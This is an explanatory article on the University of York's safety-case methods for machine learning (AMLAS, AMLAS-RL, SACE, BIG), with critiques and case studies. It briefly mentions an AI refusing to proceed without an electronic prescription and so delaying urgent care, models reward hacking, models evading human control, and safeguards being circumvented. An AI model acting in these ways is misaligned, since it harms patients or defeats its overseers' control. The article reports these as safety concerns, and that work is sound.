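# The University of York's assurance researchers and the safety case for machine learning

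## Safety cases and the York group before 2021

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, in England, develops methods for judging whether AI systems are safe enough to use. Its researchers come from safety engineering, which deals with aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices, and they think its methods can be extended to AI. The method they use most is the safety case. In 2021 they published AMLAS, a version of it for machine-learning components. They extended it to whole AI systems in 2025, and in 2026 they criticised how the developers of the most capable AI models had adopted safety cases.

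A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition comes from a UK defence standard, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses as its starting point. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk. The argument applies only to the stated use and environment, so a safety case for a pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

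### Arguments in place of rulebooks

Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to explain why its own design meets that goal. In the more familiar way of regulating a dangerous industry, the regulator lists tests and procedures, and the company shows that it followed them. The rationale for safety cases is that the people who build and run a plant know it best, and that a rulebook falls behind when the technology changes quickly.

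Standards and safety cases are more alike than they look. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the committee that writes a standard as building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Its members debate what evidence would be enough and why, then publish the list of evidence, generally without recording their reasons.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. The most recent sector to adopt them is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. According to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, inquiries into failures in the oil, nuclear and rail industries had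 shown that complying with standards was not enough. These findings explain why regulators wanted another approach, but they are not evidence that safety cases worked.

In these arguments, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers list a system's hazards in a hazard log, estimate the risk from each one, and then decide how far to reduce it. In Britain, they must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. For example, the manufacturer of a drug pump has to fit a cheap alarm that would prevent many overdoses, but may stop when the only improvement left would cost millions and prevent almost nothing. Because the cost must be grossly higher than the benefit, the manufacturer can't reject a safety measure that costs only slightly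 more than it gains.

### One claim, taken down to its evidence

An argument about hundreds of hazards is hard to follow in prose, so safety engineers draw it, most commonly in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace GSN's foundations to work at York in the 1990s by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, above all Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis. Their work builds on that of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described everyday arguments as data that support a claim by way of a reason, with room for exceptions that might defeat it. A safety argument is of this kind, because its evidence makes the top claim probable but never proves it.

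A GSN diagram has boxes for claims (called goals), for the strategy that breaks a claim into smaller ones, for context and assumptions, and for evidence (called solutions). Kelly gave a six-step procedure for filling them in. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, applies it to a simplified insulin pump:

1. State the claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Pin down its terms. "Infusion pump" means the device in a particular design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is ALARP.
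3. Choose a strategy. Here it is to deal with the identified hazards one at a time.
4. Pin down the strategy's terms. The "identified" hazards are the ones in the hazard log.
5. Write the smaller claims. The log has three entries, so there are three: the developers have adequately addressed the risk of low blood sugar, of high blood sugar and of infection. Each goes back to step 1 as a new claim.
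6. When a claim is small enough for a document to support it directly, cite the document.

One short branch of the pump argument addresses a possible objection, that a user could modify the pump so that the design document no longer describes it. The developers respond that there is no credible way to modify the pump after it ships, and they cite pre-release tests that showed the pumps to be tamper-proof. A sceptical reader can therefore see which test report to check and which claims would lose their support if it is wrong.

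Kelly's thesis also dealt with reuse, because many systems need much the same argument. A safety case pattern is a template whose blanks an engineer fills in for a particular system. The idea came from software engineering, which had borrowed it from the architect Christopher Alexander. One pattern, for example, is used to argue that risks are ALARP, and AMLAS supplies patterns for machine learning. It is hard to say how much the older patterns helped. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report very little reuse, especially between organisations, and attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experience.

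### The people and the money

McDermid directs the Centre. According to the University of York's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026), he has been a professor of software engineering at York since 1987 and first worked on the safety of AI-controlled systems in the early 2000s, on neural networks for Rolls-Royce engines and adaptive flight control for NASA. The other roles come from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team*. Ibrahim Habli, the research director, took his doctorate at York in 2009, works with the National Health Service in England on AI in healthcare, and runs SAINTS, a doctoral training centre in AI safety. Richard Hawkins, who researches safety cases for autonomous systems, was a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and a safety adviser in the nuclear industry.

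The group's large programme on AI began with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity funded partly by the profits of Lloyd's Register Group, an engineering services company. In November 2017 the University of York (2017) announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which would run for an initial five years from January 2018 with £10m from the Foundation and £2m from the university. The Programme paid for research at York and for "demonstrator" projects in which outside partners tried to assure real robots and autonomous systems. In April 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced its launch as the Programme's successor.

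The published figures for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's funding are not entirely consistent. York describes the Centre on its web page as a £10m partnership. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, also gives the £10m figure but lists a grant of £13.9m, dated 2017 to 2028. Those dates cover both the Programme and the Centre, so £13.9m is probably the Foundation's total for the two. If so, the Centre's £10m cannot all be new money from the Foundation, because adding it to the £10m from 2017 would bring the total to £20m.

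### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft first built in the 1960s, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. A safety case from 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) wrote that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod team had drawn up the safety case. In a talk to nuclear engineers some years later, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how they had done it. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few there knew that the document existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon,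 with forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, still open or poorly mitigated. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

Haddon-Cave also criticised GSN. He had seen charts that were yards long, and he warned that people who draw a diagram with "safe" in the top box are tempted to reason backwards from that answer. Several years before the Nimrod fire, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same complaints about safety cases, including that outside consultants wrote them and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice.

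Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable". In the Review, he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment help to write them. Some of this thinking came from York. McDermid and Kelly had urged that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe. Kelly had also published a list of seven traps, including the "illusion of pictures", the false confidence people get from elaborate diagrams, including those in his own notation.

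Hawkins is encouraged by another finding in the Review, that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. That seems fair for this aircraft, given how obvious the danger was, but it doesn't show how often a busy organisation with a deadline will produce a good safety case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the safety-case approach after working on the US inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argued against a safety-case regime for the United States. Leveson (2014) summarized the argument in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pass over evidence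 that it isn't. She expects this confirmation bias to affect reviewers as well.

Leveson's other objections are practical. A regulator would have to be expert in every kind of argument a company might make, and would need far more staff. Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson also reported that some American companies pushing for safety cases saw them as a way to avoid the strict procedures they then had to follow.

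Leveson argued in the same thread that a rulebook avoids confirmation bias, because a company that must follow a set process can't choose which evidence to show. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from confirmation bias too, if it is such a big problem. Leveson has a point about the company, but a committee chose the process, and if it never wrote down its reasons, an outsider can't check them for bias. A safety case at least records the reasoning so that critics can examine it.

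The York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they dismiss some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. Hawkins's remedy is to make developers challenge their own argument as they build it. After each layer, they write down the serious challenges to it and respond to each by rebutting it, changing the design or the argument, adding support for the doubtful part, or arranging checks on the system in use. In the pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that the hazard log missed allergic reactions to the materials, so the log has to change. The method is sensible, but Hawkins illustrates it on a simplified device and does not test it with a working team. The person who wrote the argument is also the first to look for holes in it, though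 an independent review comes later.

York's broader reply is that critics mistake the document for the method. For Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, the report is only a record, and the greatest strength of a safety case is arguably the mindset behind it, in which engineers keep asking, openly and from the start, how the system could hurt someone. They agree that without this mindset the exercise can sink into bureaucracy, as it did with the Nimrod. The Nimrod fits this explanation, but almost any case would. If good outcomes are always credited to the mindset and bad ones to its absence, no accident could count as evidence against safety cases.

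There is hardly any evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The main review of whether they work, which Habli, Alexander and Hawkins credit to a 2017 NASA report, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call accounts of big projects that used safety cases "little more than detailed anecdotes" and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". Five years later, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues still conceded that organisations adopt safety cases for their "face validity", meaning that the idea looks right.

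Supporters of prescriptive rules have little better evidence. Leveson points out that civil aviation uses such rules and has one of the best accident records of any industry. But earlier in the same thread Leveson had called it "dicey at best" to credit a country's accident rate to its style of regulation, and the same caution should apply to industries. Better evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare, no two projects are alike, and no company will pay to certify the same aircraft twice as an experiment.

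Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketched a study comparing three ways of justifying the software in an aircraft: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the paperwork required by the aviation software standard DO-178C. Researchers would use interviews and observation to find out whether the engineers came to understand the hazards better, then count safety incidents over five years of flying. Habli and his colleagues thought it plausible that a clearer argument might make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They were not sure that industry would fund the study.

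## AMLAS, 2021: a safety case for a machine-learning component

Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but a machine-learning model has no such specification. To build a model that detects pedestrians, developers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the marks. Because nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like, a safety engineer has no list of rules to inspect. The situations that matter most for safety are also rare in the pictures.

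York responded in February 2021 with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which explains how to build a safety case for an ML component, meaning a trained model together with the hardware and software it runs on. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside ordinary development. At each stage, the team gathers documents and test results and uses them to fill in a safety case pattern drawn in GSN. The completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

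| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable ML safety requirements; validation results | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the originals, and the model meets them |
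| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; three datasets; a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen |
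| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; realistic scenarios | A log of expected errors; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the working system |

Teams are expected to return to earlier stages as they work. A failed test at stage 5 may mean that they need to collect more data or that a requirement from stage 2 was wrong.

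### From a crossing to a number

The guidance uses a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing as a recurring example. At stage 1, the safety engineers assign the object detector its share of the car's safety requirements. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. This wording would suit a detector built with any technology. The engineers also consider the rest of the car, since a second detector that doesn't use machine learning would reduce what is required of the first.

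"Correct position" is too vague for a detector that marks each object with a bounding box, so at stage 2 the team specifies that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. The team then sets performance targets that require the component to place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the actual position in each frame and to identify whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness targets require it to perform as required across a defined range of lighting and to identify a person in any pose. Experts then review the targets, or run a simulated system that meets them to see whether it behaves safely.

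Hawkins and colleagues give these figures as examples and do not derive them, but the argument depends on 0.93 being safe enough. An overall accuracy figure also combines missed pedestrians with false alarms, which have different consequences. AMLAS warns against relying on a single measure, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later version of the method, outlines how a team could derive such a number for stop signs. The team decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It divides that by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames,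 the team can work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. In the example, the detector must be right in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.

This reasoning is sensible, but the example does not show the arithmetic, and Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

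### Data that the developers never see

At stage 3 the team writes requirements for the data, of four kinds:

- **Relevance:** the pictures must come from a camera positioned much as it will be on the car, which rules out aerial views.
- **Completeness:** they must cover all times of day, and sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and urban street lighting.
- **Accuracy:** everyone who labels the pictures must record a pedestrian's position in the same way, as the part of the body closest to the roadway.
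- **Balance:** the mix of examples must suit the intended use. The guidance illustrates this one with medicine. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on data that came 93.6% from men, though doctors would use it on women too.

Full coverage soon becomes unrealistic. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Some data would be irresponsible to collect, such as film of a small child crossing in front of a fast car. The team has to find the gaps and explain why the system is still safe enough despite them.

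The team then produces three datasets. Developers train the model on the first and test candidate models on the second. A separate group assembles the third, the verification data, and keeps it from the developers, because a developer who knows which picture the model fails on can nearly always produce a model that passes on that picture but may still fail on every similar one. If the detector misses a pedestrian in fog at dusk, the verification group wants to know whether it can cope with fog at dusk in general, and they can't find that out from a picture the developers have already worked on.

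The verification group also has a different job, which is to try to make the model fail. Its data should over-represent realistic but awkward cases, and need not be balanced or complete. The guidance gives the example of a car using full headlights in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

At stage 4 the developers train candidate models, record why they made each choice, and select the candidate that best balances the requirements. If pictures with bright sunlight produce most of the errors, they go back and collect more of those pictures. At stage 5 the verification group runs at least one check for every safety requirement, using tests, mathematical proof or both. Proofs are attractive but often cover very little. For example, a proof that a detector's answer on one picture won't change if every pixel shifts by less than 0.06 shows almost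 nothing about how the detector will perform in rain.

In Stage 6, the engineers put the model into the car. They list the assumptions behind the earlier evidence and have the car monitor them. If they tested the detector only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. They also design the car to tolerate mistakes. In one example, the detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. A majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but they seldom are, because glare that hides a pedestrian in one frame is probably still there in the next. A team that relied on majority voting would have to measure how often errors occur in consecutive frames.

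### What AMLAS takes for granted

AMLAS starts from system safety requirements written by other people and assumes they are correct. The pattern for stage 1 shows this assumption in a separate box, and the evidence for it belongs in the safety case for the whole car. If the detector needed to work at 80 metres, a team could complete all six stages for 50 metres and produce a well-organised argument even though the car was dangerous. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues tell readers not to use AMLAS on its own. York published a companion method for whole systems, SACE, in 2022.

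The guidance also focuses on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before anyone uses it. Paterson and colleagues add that they mainly have in mind traditional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

Other researchers argue in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* that approaches of this type help to ensure that the AI function is safe but don't fully address how clinicians and AI interact when they make a diagnosis. The criticism is fair, because the 2021 guidance has just a short note on allowing for human oversight and for people's tendency to trust machines too much, and it gives engineers no procedure for doing so.

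### Sepsis treatment

People have since tried AMLAS, or the thinking behind it, on hospital software, a simulated car and several other systems. Their reports show that a team can follow the method and that a safety analysis can change a design, but not that AMLAS reduces accidents, because nobody compared the harm done with and without it.

The clearest case of a changed design is a York study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used their own procedure, which, like AMLAS, derives a requirement on the model from a hazard. They took an existing model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In the workflow they designed, a doctor decides on a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final choice.

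Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant examined the workflow for ways it could go wrong. One hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can cause a heart attack or a stroke. They traced it to 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a badly chosen reward in the model's training. In a test set of 2,160 patients, clinicians had made the dose jump by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step for 3% of patients, while the model recommended such a jump for 35%. After the team changed the model's input features and its loss function (the formula that training minimises), the model's figure fell to 8%.

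A developer who looked only at the model's overall performance could easily have missed this, so the hazard analysis was useful. But 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The team required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" but set no numerical limit, so whether the new model meets the requirement is a matter of opinion. The test used old hospital records, and no patient received a dose on the model's advice.

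A second sepsis study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), did apply AMLAS by name. In it, Festor, Jia and colleagues examined the AI Clinician, an earlier model from Imperial College London. They defined four plainly dangerous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. They then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each such decision, a figure they reached by trial and error. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, clinicians had made a dangerous decision 21,489 times. The original model would have made 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929.

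Festor and colleagues report this as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians. About half of that reduction existed before the safety work began, and the retraining cut dangerous choices by just under 6%. The counts also come from the training data, which would not count as verification under AMLAS. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, possibly on purpose, so some of their "dangerous" choices may have been reasonable.

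### A Swedish car and two British companies

The fullest test of AMLAS by outsiders is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it at the research institute RISE, Lund University and several Swedish companies, and published the software and its complete safety case for anyone to reuse. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), they say they believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it.

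They completed all six stages, produced the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for, and judged their own evidence sufficient. The safety case was large even though they had kept the range of driving conditions as small as they could. A real car must handle far more conditions, so its case would presumably be much larger.

Borg and colleagues reported three difficulties. Training on simulated images particularly weakened the negative examples, those without a pedestrian, probably because a simulator contains only the objects somebody thought to put in it. The usual metrics for object detectors were unintuitive, and the team needed training to understand them. Finally, the formula for choosing the best model determined important trade-offs, such as the one between missed pedestrians and needless braking, so the whole team had to agree on it first.

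SMIRK's builders set out to follow AMLAS from the start. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) looked at two manufacturers that had not. The review had authors from NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's IT in England, and drew on three one-hour workshops with each manufacturer. One makes software that reads mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care.

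Both companies agreed with starting from the safety of the whole system, but neither did so explicitly. They judged safety mostly by performance scores, reasoning that a more accurate model is safer. Neither set safety requirements for its data under the four headings. They agreed that developers shouldn't see the verification data, though one said that extra data might be hard to get. The same company expected its engineers to see safety as extra work that took them away from their real job. The manufacturers' input also suggested that software should fill in most of the logs.

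The review concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if it comes with extra guidance, which the NHS has since published. Its most serious criticism was that AMLAS has no stages after deployment, when hospitals need to monitor a model and approve changes to it. It also recommended that the hospital, as well as the manufacturer, have a defined part in deployment. The evidence for its favourable conclusion is thin, because two companies took part and neither had applied the method. York's own programme also funded the work, and Habli co-wrote the review.

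### Learning by trial and error

The sepsis models already fell outside AMLAS's main scope because they use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions earn the most reward. In 2025 York published AMLAS-RL, a version for this kind of learning. As Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, such a model usually generates its own experience, often in a simulator, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. At stage 3 the team therefore writes three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The simulator, rather than a dataset, has to meet the four data requirements. For example, it must reproduce real physics accurately and cover the whole operating environment.

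Stage 2 also changes. Engineers have to set requirements for whole sequences of actions, because one turn of a steering wheel is rarely safe or unsafe in itself. Throughout, they also watch for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. It appeared to pass in the developers' 1,000 trials, reaching the goal 60.2% of the time. It also passed the verification team's 500 random trials, reaching the goal in 60.8% of them. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and average time in unsafe zones rose from about 15.5 steps to 23.5. Imrie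 and colleagues advised going back to stage 3.

This is a good example of why a separate team should look for problems, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. With 250 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about six percentage points, so 57.6% is statistically indistinguishable from 60%. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is more convincing, but the requirement sets a limit for every mission, while the test result is an average. A vehicle that averages 15.5 steps could exceed 20 on many missions. An independent reviewer of the safety case should catch a mismatch like that. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

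### Who uses it

Besides the NHS guidance, Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and an international standard on AI in road vehicles. They also cite aerospace applications, including a wildfire alert system.

A team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed hazards that the designers had not foreseen. In one case, the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map, and the team had to reopen the hazard analysis from stage 1. The 2025 version of AMLAS makes more allowance for such discoveries. It separates automatic checks on the model's performance from slower reviews of whether the safety requirements still fit the way people use the system. Paterson and colleagues still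 consider the design of that monitoring an unsolved problem.

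## From components to general-purpose models, 2024 to 2025

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already written for a known system. Nobody can write them for a general-purpose model, which is built without a particular final system in mind. A company that trains a large language model doesn't know whether its customers will use it to draft emails, plan a ship's route or advise a nurse. It therefore can't derive a numerical requirement from a specific situation, such as a pedestrian crossing 50 metres away.

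In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable of these models, known as frontier models. These safety cases were based mainly on what a model can do. York's researchers responded by asking how such work could fit with traditional safety engineering, first in a discussion paper and then in the BIG argument of March 2025.

### Upstream and downstream

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream safety" to mean the assessment of a system in its context of use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

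"Upstream safety" is the developer's assessment of a model's capabilities, whatever the model is eventually used for. The developer might test whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon, or whether it could evade human control. The developer runs benchmarks and has a red team of experts look for weaknesses, then retrains the model or adds safeguards such as filters.

Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues call that success rate a long way from acceptable, but add that what is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

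McDermid and colleagues also translate the developers' terms into those of safety engineering. Google DeepMind had defined "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer acts to reduce it, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the ability to speed up AI research. The researchers class these levels, which a safety engineer would not call hazards or failures, as "particular risks", a term for a single failure with far-reaching consequences. Their standard example is an aircraft engine bursting out of its casing, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines as well as reduce thrust.

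Some of the thresholds could also be common causes, where one problem produces several failures. A model that accelerates AI research might produce all the other dangerous capabilities. Autonomy, which here means a model's ability to acquire resources to run more copies of itself, could lead to many harms or to something harmless, such as a large number of cat pictures. McDermid and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the risk or benefit without knowing the application.

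The translation is useful because engineers already know how to design for such events. For example, they can keep hydraulic lines apart without predicting why an engine will burst. McDermid and colleagues want the same approach for AI, with several different safeguards and no single point of failure.

They apply this to a part of DeepMind's framework that calls for a safety case for keeping incidents below a set number. They object that any number above zero seems too high for harms this severe. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, when other safeguards would still have to fail before anyone was harmed. That would work only if the safeguards rarely failed together. The count would also leave out every attempt that no safeguard detected.

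### An electric motor out of context

The car industry has a precedent for analysing a part before anyone knows where it will go. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, allows a "safety element out of context". One of the three York researchers had advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for vehicles, and found it difficult. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It might also use one or two motors to drive only the rear wheels. The same fault could have different effects in each layout, so the analysts had to consider them all, which was more complex than analysing one actual car.

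In the example, analysis out of context is laborious but possible, since an engineer can work through four layouts. The comparison is more worrying for a language model, because nobody can list all its uses.

McDermid and colleagues therefore propose that upstream researchers describe the general ways models go wrong, such as distributional shift, where the world differs from the training data. Downstream engineers would then work out what each one means for their own system. For a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, they would check whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

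Regulators could divide the work in a similar way. A maritime authority would assess a model that plans voyages, and a national AI regulator would look at risks that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system failing at once. McDermid and colleagues call the link between general failures and particular hazards a research issue. They think engineers would need software to do much of the analysis, because the traditional methods are too slow to do by hand.

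### The BIG argument, from ethics down

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues published it as a GSN structure with an ethics argument at the top. That argument rests on one or more arguments about whole systems, and each of those rests on arguments about the purpose-specific or general-purpose models inside the system. Where a developer has adapted a general-purpose model for a narrow job, the diagram can link the two models.

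The ethics layer uses PRAISE, York's argument pattern for the ethical acceptability of an AI system. Its central claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. To support this claim, the team argues that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and doesn't unduly restrict people's choices, then considers all three together and justifies the trade-offs. The team also argues that no group bears all of the risk while getting none of the benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

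This covers a case that a hazard log would miss, in which a system has a low total risk but places nearly all of it on people who gain nothing. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

They illustrate one such method with a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has to watch the user, and it can control the curtains and heating and contact a support team. If a half-dressed user asks it to open the curtains, respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with protecting their privacy and dignity. Stakeholders write rules for such situations in a formal language, and software helps to find rules that conflict or repeat each other. People still have to decide which of two conflicting rules matters more.

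### A satellite that looks for fires

The next layer uses SACE, York's 2022 method for whole autonomous systems. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, which the team has to show both inside and outside the operating context it has defined. The team identifies hazardous scenarios, writes requirements and operating limits to control them, and then passes these down through successive levels of the design. The argument would fail if the team had overlooked a hazard, so the diagram also points to a separate argument that its list of hazardous scenarios is good enough.

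Habli and colleagues work through the requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires. A neural network on board examines the images and alerts a ground station, which avoids the delay of sending all the images down for processing. There are two hazards. The emergency services may miss a fire, or they may send crews to a fire that doesn't exist and have too few left for a real one. The service must therefore:

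- locate an active fire to within 200 metres of its true position;
- inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting;
- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest;
- raise false alarms no more often than the current fire alert service, which averages 52 a month.

These requirements apply to the whole service, and a better neural network can't meet all of them. If the satellite passes over a forest every 12 hours, it will often see a fire too late for the 3-hour limit, however good the detector is. The engineers would need more satellites or another source of reports. The 95% target also covers only fires that the instrument captures, so a fire that starts and spreads between passes doesn't count as a miss.

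The targets also conflict, since a more sensitive detector will usually raise more false alarms. The cap on false alarms clearly comes from the existing service, but matching that service doesn't show that either the service or the detector is good enough. SACE calls for a separate argument that the requirements are sufficient, but Habli and colleagues don't give one for this example, so the 95% is unexplained, like the 0.93 in the AMLAS pedestrian example.

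Safety outside the operating context usually depends on the system's architecture. An aircraft can monitor an AI component and switch to a simpler conventional one when performance drops below a threshold. Habli and colleagues point out, however, that in flight there is usually nothing to compare an image classifier's output with, so the monitor may not detect the drop.

The system layer also covers the people around the AI, to whom AMLAS gave little attention. In one intensive care example, standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug by drip. In an emergency, a busy doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

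### Two kinds of model

For a purpose-specific model, BIG uses AMLAS, and the sepsis study shows how a hazard can reach all the way into training. To discourage sudden changes in the dose of vasopressor, the engineers added this term to the model's loss function:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A change in dose of 0.75 or less adds no penalty. A change of 1.0 adds 0.25λ, and larger changes add more. Readers of the safety case can trace this term to the harms it was meant to prevent, which Habli and colleagues list as dangerously low or high blood pressure and disturbed heart rhythms.

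A hospital that buys access to a frontier model can't do the same, because another company trained the model before the hospital had identified any hazards. The hospital may be able to fine-tune the model, but it mostly has to rely on safeguards around the model and on whatever evidence the developer can provide about it.

For that evidence, BIG borrows from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), whose *Safety Cases* proposed four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

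- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system couldn't cause one given the control measures in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

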